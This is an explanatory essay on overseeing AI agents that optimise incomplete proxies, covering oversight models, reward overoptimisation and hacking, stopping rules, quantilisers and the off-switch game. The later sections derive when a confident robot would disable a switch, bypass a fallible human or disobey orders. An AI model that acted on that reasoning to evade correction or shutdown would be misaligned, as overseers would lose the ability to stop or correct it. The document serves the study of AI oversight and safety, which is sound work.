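In the interactive version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human checks on the robot at intervals of length δ. If she keeps the current proxy, the robot continues along the same path. If she replaces the proxy, the robot starts optimising the new one from the current state of the world. If she sends OFF, the world stays as it is, so stopping the robot prevents further harm but doesn't undo harm already done.

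Their first result about this version, Proposition 3, concerns a human who knows that the robot will raise the proxy but nothing else about how it will behave. She picks the plan whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The proposition shows that this plan is to send OFF immediately, for a gain of zero.

The proof describes a robot that raises one attribute in the proxy at a tiny rate, ε, and lowers an attribute the proxy omits at the rate 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, happiness rises by 0.01 a day while beauty falls by 100 a day. The robot is doing what the human asked, because the proxy is rising, but it can still do serious damage before even the earliest check. In Neth's example, where beauty cannot fall below 0, such a robot could reduce true utility from 6 to about 3 almost at once.

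Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves call this result unsatisfying and unsurprising. An off switch is useless to someone who expects the worst between any two checks, because she would never turn the robot on. To benefit from the robot, she has to be able to rule out some of the ways it might raise the proxy.

They do this by assuming that the robot is efficient, meaning that it never moves an attribute further from its starting value than it has to for a given gain in the proxy. From happiness x = 3 and beauty y = 3, it would not go to x = 3.5 and y = 2, because it could reach the same happiness and leave beauty at 3. It might go to x = 4 and y = 2, because that much happiness is impossible with any more beauty. Similarly, an efficient service that ranks videos could reduce the diversity of its content to earn more revenue, but no further than that gain requires.

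The assumption that the agent is efficient in this sense is substantial. A coding agent does not meet it if it deletes files unnecessarily, or overwrites a database because that is quicker than reading it. Only a check that comes early enough helps the human in the model with such waste.

### Choosing what the proxy should mention

If the robot is efficient, the human can use Theorem 3 to choose a proxy such that, near the current state, anything the robot does to raise the proxy also raises true utility. She calculates the sensitivity of every attribute (what it adds to true utility per unit of resource) and includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the proxy. She gives these attributes the value they have in true utility when all the others stay at their present levels.

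The robot can increase these attributes only by using spare resources or taking resources from the other attributes. Each unit it takes will produce more true utility in its new use than it did in its old one, so the exchange is a gain. However, the sensitivities change as the robot moves. The proof shows that the gain grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the possible error grows with the square of that distance. The gain is therefore larger than the error for small enough moves, but the error can exceed it for larger ones.

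When the spare resources run out in Neth's example and w is 1, beauty is more sensitive than happiness, so the human should make beauty the proxy. The robot then gives up some happiness for beauty, and true utility rises from 6.585 to 6.644, where both attributes are about 3.32. She should then send OFF, because a robot that kept optimising beauty would overdo it, as it did with happiness. If w is 0.25, beauty has a sensitivity of only 0.045, compared with 0.12 for happiness, so she should keep happiness as the proxy until x reaches 4. Two humans with these different values of w should therefore send the robot different instructions, even though they see the same world and the same readings.

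The guarantee no longer holds when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal. In Neth's example this happens at the best feasible state, but with more attributes it can happen before that state is reached. Suppose the sensitivities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the proxy can mention only one attribute. Moving resources from the third attribute to either of the others would help. But if the human puts only the first in the proxy, the robot might take resources from the second, which has no benefit initially and then does harm.

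Proposition 5 avoids this by also requiring the robot to keep every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, because nothing else changes. At each check, the human puts the most and least sensitive attributes into the proxy, so the robot moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best feasible state.

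Their service that ranks videos and posts can illustrate the process, with revenue and engagement quality again starting at 2, and diversity and well-being at 6. Under its limit on the sum of squares, the lowest attribute is always the most sensitive. If the robot finishes optimising each proxy before the human sends the next, four proxies are enough:

| Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
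|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| Engagement and well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each proxy includes at most two attributes, yet the service reaches the highest true utility its resources allow. A single proxy of revenue and engagement would have led to a true utility of about 14.1.

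Leaving everything else unchanged would be much harder in a real system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the set of attributes to protect is presumably large and unknown, and that both this restriction and the efficient, interactive robot raise difficult problems in practice.

### What the human in the model already knows

All these results assume that the human knows the sensitivities. She has to know how much each attribute matters at the current state and how many resources it uses, including attributes the proxy leaves out. She cannot find the two most sensitive attributes out of a hundred without some information about all hundred.

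Neth objects that this assumes away the original problem, because people would have to measure true utility to measure sensitivity. In the table above, the human must notice when well-being has fallen from 6 to 4.47, though the service's designers could hardly measure it. Neth asks why they would need a proxy if they could measure well-being that well.

A partial answer is that a person may know far more than she can write down. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell motivate their model by the difficulty of giving the robot a complete list of what people care about. If she knows more than she can list, a series of short instructions can be useful even though she could never give a complete one. She also needs to know how attributes compare only at the present state, not in every state the robot might bring about.

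But this answer helps only people who have the information and find it hard to pass on. A teacher who knows her pupils well might be able to tell a tutoring system each week to spend less time on tests and more on stories, but a ministry that sees only a table of scores could not, however often the system prompted it for a new proxy.

The human can also stop the robot without knowing the sensitivities. To send OFF, she only has to judge whether the robot's current exchange is a bad one, whereas choosing the best new proxy requires ranking the attributes by what they yield per unit of resource. She can therefore prevent a loss even if she cannot direct the robot to the best feasible state.

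### How long a check can wait

The human must also have the right knowledge in time, and Proposition 4 gives a condition for this. If the robot never moves faster than some speed ε and the time between checks is δ, it travels at most ε times δ between checks. The human's choice of proxies guarantees improvement as long as every state within that distance lies in the region where Theorem 3 holds. A robot that moves twice as fast therefore needs checks twice as often to keep the same guarantee.

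Suppose that w is 1 in Neth's example and that happiness, the proxy, rises by 0.1 a day from 3. True utility peaks on about day 6, and the gain is gone by day 10. The robot runs out of beauty to trade midway through day 13. Someone who checks once a fortnight will find that the process has finished and that true utility is 4.248.

More frequent checks help only if the overseer uses them well. Imagine that she can measure true utility at each check, compares it with the figure from the check before, or with the start, and stops the robot the first time it has fallen. The results are:

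| Days between checks | Day on which she stops the robot | Change in true utility since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | +0.51 |
| 2 | 8 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 9 | +0.24 |
| 4 | 12 | −1.10 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 14 | −1.75 |
| 14 | 14 | −1.75 |

Checking every week is no better than checking every fortnight. On day 7 true utility is 6.51, which is higher than at the start, so she lets the robot continue even though true utility has been falling for about a day. Checking every four days is worse than checking every five for the same reason. True utility is 6.400 on day 4, when it is still rising, and 6.402 on day 8, when it is falling, so she sees a slight increase and lets the robot continue.

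An overseer who could tell on day 7 that things were getting worse would stop the robot then and keep a gain of 0.51. She might notice, for example, that beauty had started to fall and know that people would not accept the exchange. She would need less information than an overseer who measures true utility exactly, but she would have to know whether things were improving or worsening at that moment, rather than how much they had changed in total since her last visit.

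Delay has a similar effect. If effects on people take four days to show, even an overseer who watches constantly will not see the peak until about day 10, by which time the gain has disappeared.

The human also has to check more often as the world gets closer to the best state. Suppose she makes beauty the proxy at x = 3.585 and y = 3, and beauty rises by 0.1 a day. People stay better off than they were when she chose it for nearly six days. If she starts the same proxy at x = 3.4 and y = 3.24, they stay better off for only about a day and a half. The remaining improvement is small by then, so she may reasonably send OFF and accept a slightly worse result instead of supervising constantly.

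Supervision takes a lot of human effort in practice, and a system's test score can be a poor guide to how much supervision it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

The same paper cites a survey by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% of 86 deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The number of steps matters less than how much they can change. An agent that can transfer money may do lasting harm in a single step, while rewording a paragraph ten times changes little.

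### Harm that stopping cannot undo

In the interactive model, a human who acts late can often recover. For example, on day 14 she can make beauty the proxy, and the robot will start to rebuild it. Flo, who reviewed the work for the Alignment Newsletter, found it interesting that the frequency of new proxies matters even when changes are reversible.

Neth's example shows how a late check can harm people even then. If beauty rises by 0.1 a day from 0, true utility takes 20 days to return to its starting level of 6. People are worse off than at the start from day 10 to day 34. If the overseer had stopped the robot on day 7, people would have been better off throughout.

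Other losses are permanent. If the agent destroys the beauty of an ancient forest, no later proxy will bring it back within anyone's lifetime. The overseer therefore has to foresee the loss, not just recognise it when it appears, and judge a state of the world that nobody has yet experienced. That brings her closer to the designer's task, because she has to know what people would think of outcomes they cannot observe. Anyone can recognise that a collision between two trains is bad, but to prevent one with an off switch, the overseer has to notice how the agent has set the track switches before the trains arrive.

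*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, argues that if an agent asks for approval after it has already taken an irreversible action, the exchange "is notification rather than control". The survey argues that the person must be able to inspect the evidence, reject or change the plan, pause the work, withdraw the agent's access and restore a safe state. It also suggests that people contribute most when they deal with unusual events and important decisions, rather than approving every routine action.

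*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise accepts that people cannot approve every action when an agent carries out long sequences of them. It recommends that people decide at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. This fits the model, because a long interval between checks is less dangerous when the agent can do little permanent harm in that time. But someone must know beforehand which actions are irreversible and which of them people would mind.

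The same document proposes relaxing the need for approval as an agent proves reliable. A good record is relevant evidence when the concern is that an agent follows its instructions badly, but it may be misleading when the agent optimises an incomplete proxy, because the early gains can come from spare resources and do not show what the agent will do when those run out. In Neth's example with w = 1, true utility rises every day for the first five days. An overseer who then took this as proof of reliability and moved from daily to weekly checks would next look on day 12, when true utility would be 4.90, more than one unit below its starting value.

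## Stopping rules that need only partial knowledge

An overseer who cannot judge true utility directly may still know roughly how far the proxy departs from it, or that the way people do things now causes no great harm. Researchers have used this kind of knowledge to develop rules for when to stop an agent and limits on what it may change.

### Stopping by the angle between proxy and true reward

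*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from a limit on how much the proxy and true utility disagree. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. The reward it trains on is the proxy, and a "true reward" corresponds to true utility.

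In their geometry, policies are points and rewards are directions. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its position is given by how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Multiplying each of these frequencies by the matching reward and adding the results gives the policy's total reward. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which the total rises fastest. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree. At 0°, they rank all policies identically.

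An agent that raises the proxy as fast as possible first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If θ, the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, is below 90°, true reward rises too. But the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and when the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it. Each later turn takes its path further from the proxy's direction. Once the path is more than 90° from the true reward's direction, true reward falls.

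The overseer can work out how far the agent has turned from the proxy's direction by measuring how fast the proxy rises. If the agent's path makes an angle φ with that direction, each unit of distance raises the proxy by cos φ times the full rate. The true reward's direction is at most θ from the proxy's, so it is at most φ + θ from the path. True reward therefore cannot fall while φ + θ is at most 90°, or equivalently while cos φ is at least sin θ. The agent must stop when its next step would raise the proxy, per unit of distance, by less than sin θ times the full rate. If θ is 30°, that threshold is half the full rate.

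The same geometry works in Neth's example, where true utility is x + w·y and the proxy is happiness, x. The angle is 45° if w, the weight on beauty, is 1. It is about 14° if w is 0.25 and 2.3° if w is 0.04. Suppose that the overseer assumes one of these angles and the robot starts from x = 3 and y = 3. True utility then changes as follows:

| Angle she assumes | Happiness when the robot stops | Change if w = 1 | Change if w = 0.25 | Change if w = 0.04 |
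|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 3.585 | +0.59 | +0.59 | +0.59 |
| 14° | 4 | 0 | +0.75 | +0.96 |
| 2.3° | 4.248 | −1.75 | +0.50 | +1.13 |

The correct angle stops the robot exactly at the peak in each case because it encodes the weight on beauty, so an overseer who knows one knows the other. However, she needs only an upper bound on the angle. Any bound from about 34° to 90° stops the robot at 3.585, where its spare resources run out, and she keeps a gain of 0.59 whatever w is. She still has to measure the distance the robot moves, including changes in beauty, so she must be able to see the side effects even if she cannot value them.

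Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the problem arises in small simulated worlds, such as grids, grids with a cliff, and branching trees. They drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random and trained agents with increasing intensity. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it also stopped agents that would have done no harm. The average loss of true reward from stopping early ranged from 10% in randomly generated worlds to 44% in grids with a cliff, and some runs lost all of it. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

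The loss arises because the rule guards against every true reward within the angle. When the rule stops the agent, going on would hurt people whose true reward lies in the least favourable direction, but it would help most of the others. Assuming too large an angle only forgoes more reward, whereas with too small an angle the agent may do as much damage as it would with no rule.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. They also sketch a procedure in which the agent trains until some possible true reward within the angle would start to fall, then asks for a better estimate of the true reward and a tighter bound before it continues. The overseer would not have to supervise the agent constantly, but she would still have to supply the better estimate each time.

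### Curves fitted with a gold reward

Another approach is to measure where the turning point came in earlier systems and expect it in a similar place. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied language models from the GPT-3 series trained with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which they would prefer.

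Measuring true preferences throughout training would have required a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise a proxy and measure the gold score at every stage.

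They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they generated n answers from the language model and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changed the language model itself. They used the KL divergence to measure how far each method had moved the answers from their starting distribution. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

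If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

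The best-of-n gain, αd − βd², peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gain there is α²/(4β), and it falls back to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to n of about 147. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

An overseer who knew α and β could stop at the peak without looking at any answers. A small error would lose her little of the gain, since the curve is flat near the top. If β were 0.25 and she took it to be 0.2, she would stop at d = 2.5 and keep 94% of the best gain. If she took it to be 0.125, she would stop at d = 4, where the gain is zero.

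But α and β come from fitting the gold scores, which a real overseer doesn't have. She could fit the curve on a small system, using costly human judgements, and extrapolate. The results partly support this, because the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, though less regularly with the amount of training data. She also couldn't apply a limit on d from one method to another, since reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for similar results. Adding a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

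The gold reward is also a proxy for what people want. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) likewise used a large reward model as the true reward in an experiment with a language model. They did not train a policy on this reward model for comparison, because they found that with enough optimisation the policy could exploit the model's errors too.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's choices between answers in place of the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a proxy score based on written marking criteria. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising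 to 72%. By step 600 the gap had widened from 29 to 44 points. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data and the distance from the starting policy as separate budgets, and notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. Without one, an overseer who collects more comparisons cannot calculate how much further she can safely optimise.

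### Detecting the turning point without a gold reward

According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the standard way to study overoptimisation is to compare average proxy and gold scores on fresh prompts. Outside a laboratory, the overseer needs some other sign that the turning point has passed. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 look for such a sign in the model's internal activity, its behaviour or the pattern of its scores.

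*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) examines a language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In its example, the reward model had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The hidden states for overoptimised answers differed clearly from those for normal ones, but the comparison covers only eight answers of each kind, already sorted into the two groups.

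*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a detector of reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly by true utility, to decide when to stop training. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this produced better answers than training with a KL penalty. The detector needs no gold score while it runs. But GPT-4 judged which answers were better and identified the cases of hacking, so the result depends on how well GPT-4's judgements match what people want.

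*SimHack* (2026) uses a simulator to forecast, before training, when detectable reward hacking will begin in a new training set-up. The researchers built the simulator from 325 recorded training runs on programming problems, which covered 33 set-ups and more than 19.3 million attempted solutions and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. Its forecasts were more accurate than estimates from five real runs of the new set-up. Using them to choose and order the training problems delayed the start of hacking by 96.6% and improved performance on the task.

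These are the most substantial numbers among the recent detection papers, but the simulator learns from hacking that a detector has already caught. If a tutoring system slowly reduced pupils' curiosity, such data would not show it unless somebody had measured curiosity. Programming is also a favourable case, since people can often check whether a program does what they asked.

An overseer might instead train several reward models and stop when they disagree, but the models may all be wrong together. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models which share their initial training make correlated errors. The paper relies on audits, which use the gold reward instead of guesswork at intervals during training, and argues that frequent audits reduce the proxy reward that the gold reward does not support. *Whether or Where?* (2026) offers a diagnostic for best-of-n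 based on the highest scores, and recommends it for checks before release, with independent verification against ground truth. These methods help an overseer consult true preferences less often and choose when to do so, but she still has to consult them.

### Freezing what the proxy leaves out

Other proposals limit what the robot may change rather than when it must stop. One requires the robot to leave every attribute the proxy doesn't mention unchanged, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 5. Their Proposition 2 applies the same restriction to a single proxy that the human never replaces. In Neth's example, a robot that may not change beauty raises happiness from 3 to 3.585 and then has nothing left to do. Because beauty stays the same, people gain 0.585 whatever weight they give it.

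Designers need a complete list of what must not change. Suppose people also care about quiet, which starts at 3, and true utility is the sum of all three attributes. The budget is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 28, where z is quiet. If the designers freeze both beauty and quiet, true utility rises from 9 to 9.585. If they freeze beauty but forget quiet, the robot uses up quiet instead of beauty to increase happiness, and true utility falls to 7.248.

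Freezing can also prevent improvements. In the earlier example of test results and pupils' rest, a robot free to change rest raised true utility from 2 to 8. If it must leave rest unchanged, it can do nothing, because tired pupils already use up the whole budget.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that some researchers avoid writing a list by penalising changes to the overall state of the world, measured, for instance, against how the world would have been without the agent. But a penalty on all change needs a scale on which moving a thousand grains of sand counts for less than breaking one vase, and setting that scale requires deciding what people care about.

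### Sampling from trusted behaviour

A quantiliser starts with actions that people already trust. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. Her abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash because nothing in its goal rules that out.

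The designer supplies a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human trader, would take each action. The quantiliser ranks the actions by the proxy and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined probability reaches some fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability. (*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact definition that also handles ties.) With q = 0.1, it samples from the top tenth of the trader's actions, as ranked by the proxy.

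A quantiliser limits expected harm even when nobody knows which actions are harmful. It multiplies the probability of each action it keeps by at most 1/q, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted source. If the trusted source is a trader who would start a crash once in 10,000 decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would start one at most once in 1,000, while an agent that maximised the proxy might start one every time.

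The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If the trader would actually start a crash once in 100 decisions, q = 0.1 allows a crash once in 10, and q = 0.01 allows one every time. The risk also grows with repetition. Even if each decision independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 1,000 decisions is about 63%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple, and asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour is an obvious candidate for tasks that people already do, but new tasks may have no such record.

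The designer also has to choose q. A small q permits more harm, while a large one gives up most of the benefit of optimising, because the factor of 1/q limits good actions as well. With q = 0.01, the agent makes a brilliant trade at most once in 10,000 decisions if a human would make it once in a million. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent could adjust such a threshold for itself.

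### Staying where the proxy is reliable

Laidlaw and colleagues also start from a base policy, but they use it to define what makes a proxy reasonable. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation, r, with true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimising such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy as long as cars behave as human drivers do. But optimising it leads the automated cars to block motorway on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

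Their main theorem limits the damage by how far the agent strays from the base policy. They measure the distance with the χ² divergence, which averages how many times more often the agent does something than the base policy does, minus one. Let D be the square root of this divergence and G the proxy's gain over the base policy, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

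(G − D√(1 − r²)) / r

With r = 0.8, D = 2 and G = 1.5, the guaranteed gain is 0.375. If an agent spent all its time on behaviour that made up 1% of the base policy's behaviour, D would be about 10, and the proxy would have to rise by about 6 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any gain. If the base policy never behaves in that way, the theorem guarantees no gain.

This is closely related to the angle rule. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and √(1 − r²) is its sine, so the guarantee holds while the proxy's gain per unit of distance stays above that sine. The advantage is that people can estimate r by rating a sample of familiar behaviour. If they overestimate it, the guarantee can fail. If r were really 0.5 in the example above, the lower limit would be −0.46 instead of 0.375.

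In training, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to D from the proxy. They compared this with other penalties in several simulations, with these results for true reward (higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands):

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
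| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language-model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in every task. In traffic control and insulin dosing, it also gave more than four-fifths of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it gave only about a ninth.

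The insulin task also shows why the measure of distance from the base policy matters. The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities of individual actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks close to the base policy on that measure, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in the states the agent reaches detects this drift.

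These figures are for the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried in each task, which they needed the true reward to identify. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, which again assumes that the correlation is right. To find r, someone has to rate a sample of ordinary behaviour by true utility, and the sample has to include the attributes that the proxy leaves out.

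## Why an agent might let itself be switched off

All these rules assume that the agent stops when the overseer tells it to. A robot that is certain that its proxy is correct, like the one that fetches coffee, only loses by stopping, because it doesn't treat the order to stop as evidence that its work was bad.

Suppose instead that the robot's objective is the overseer's true utility itself, and that the robot is unsure what that is. An order to stop is then evidence that its work is not serving her well, because she would be unlikely to halt it otherwise. If the robot also expects her to know her true utility better than it does, it can have a reason to let her switch it off.

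### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this idea into a game with one human, one robot and one decision. The robot is considering an action that would give the human a utility of U, which may be positive or negative. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each value it might take. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** The robot carries out the action without giving her a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling the switch. The payoff is U.
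- **Switch itself off.** The payoff is 0.
- **Defer.** The robot tells her what it proposes and waits. The payoff is U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.

The human and the robot receive the same payoff in every case. A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise, so deferring to her yields U or 0, whichever is larger. If the robot acts without deferring, the payoff is U, and if it switches itself off, the payoff is 0. Deferring therefore does at least as well as either alternative for every value of U, and so also on average. If the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, deferring is strictly better on average, because it avoids the loss from acting when U is negative and keeps the gain that would be lost by switching off when U is positive.

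For example, suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

| Option | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Without the third option, the robot would switch itself off, and the human would lose a 60% chance of gaining 10.

The proof holds even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good, but the incentive to defer becomes small. Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with an average of 1. The expected value of deferring to a rational human is higher than that of acting by 0.40 if the standard deviation is 2, by 0.08 if it is 1, and by 0.004 if it is 0.5.

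### A human who makes mistakes

Rational humans in this sense never make the wrong choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the contrasting example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge of how well the car is doing it.

Suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the example above, deferring brings +10 if the action is good and she approves it, and −20 if it is bad and she approves it by mistake. Its expected value is

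0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%. The robot can tolerate many mistakes here because its best alternative is to do nothing.

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e. Deferring is now better only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. The possible gain and loss haven't changed, but the robot is more confident, so acting without deferring is worth more.

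In general, let the action bring a gain g with probability p and a loss l otherwise, and suppose that acting has a positive expected value, pg − (1 − p)l. Deferring is worth (1 − e)pg − e(1 − p)l. Subtracting the first from the second shows that deferring is better if

e < (1 − p)l / (pg + (1 − p)l)

The numerator is the expected loss that an infallible human would prevent. The denominator is this loss plus the expected gain that a mistaken human would block. If acting has a negative expected value, the robot compares deferring with switching off, and the numerator becomes pg. In both cases the threshold is at most one half, so a human who judges no better than a coin toss gives the robot no positive reason to defer.

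With g = 10 and l = 20, the threshold falls quickly as the robot grows more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an infallible human | Error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is completely certain that the action is good will override anyone who might be wrong.

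Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of human error, in which people seldom make mistakes when the stakes are high. The human approves an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), and a larger β makes her choices more random. If β is 5, she wrongly rejects an action worth +10 about 12% of the time and wrongly approves one worth −20 about 2% of the time. With p = 0.9, deferring to her is worth 7.9, so the robot defers. If β is 10, the error rates rise to 27% and 12%, deferring is worth only 6.3, and the robot acts.

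If a designer tries to strengthen the incentive by making the robot very unsure of what people want, the robot will discount good evidence about their preferences and propose worse actions. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

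### What the human has to know

The game assumes that the human knows U, without explaining how, and the result depends on this assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show what happens if her answer has nothing to do with U. If she approves with a fixed probability r, deferring is worth r times as much as acting, which is −2r in the first example and 7r in the second. This can never exceed the better of acting and switching off. If she approves everything, deferring is worth exactly as much as acting, so the robot has no reason to prefer deferring.

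To know U, the human needs the same knowledge as an overseer who has to stop an agent in time. A ministry that sees only test scores lacks it, and would gladly approve a plan to drill pupils all day. It might be careful, honest and consistent, yet in the terms of the game it would be making a mistake, because it would be approving an action with negative U. The error rate e therefore covers ignorance as well as carelessness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a solution to the incentive problem that works only if the human has largely solved the information problem. (When each side has private information, even an aligned agent may resist shutdown, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes of a later version of the model.)

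The ministry's mistakes would also be lopsided, since it would approve nearly every bad plan that raised scores but seldom reject a good one. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow for this by giving the human separate error rates for good and bad actions. They also drop the assumption that the robot's belief follows a bell curve. They find that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it is not, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case.

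Let e₁ be her chance of rejecting a good action and e₂ her chance of approving a bad one. Where acting has a positive expected value, deferring is better if

(1 − e₂)(1 − p)l > e₁pg

The robot does better to let the human switch it off when the loss she prevents is greater than the gain she blocks. Suppose an action is good with probability p = 0.9, and that a good action gains g = 10 while a bad one loses l = 20. A human who catches every bad action can then reject up to 22% of good ones before the robot does better to bypass her. If she catches only one bad action in ten, the limit is about 2%. An overseer who judges by the proxy also catches few bad actions, because any action that raises the proxy looks good to her.

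So the case for deferring to a sufficiently reliable human does not depend on bell curves or on one particular pattern of error. Wängberg and colleagues claim to cover every pattern, but their five-number formula is exact only if the human's chance of misjudging a good action does not depend on how good it is, and likewise for bad actions. Suppose good actions are worth 2 or 18, equally often, and the human wrongly rejects only those worth 2. The formula multiplies the average gain of 10 by her success rate of one half, giving 5 per good action, but she secures an average of 9. If she rejected only those worth 18, she would secure an average of 1. An overseer's error rate can therefore be misleading unless it is clear which cases she gets wrong.

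### Disobeying in order to help

The robot in the off-switch game asks the human once, about one action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a human who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot estimates her preferences from all her orders, then takes the action that looks best by that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of her is correct, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order. The robot that estimates her preferences in this way obeys every order only if she is rational.

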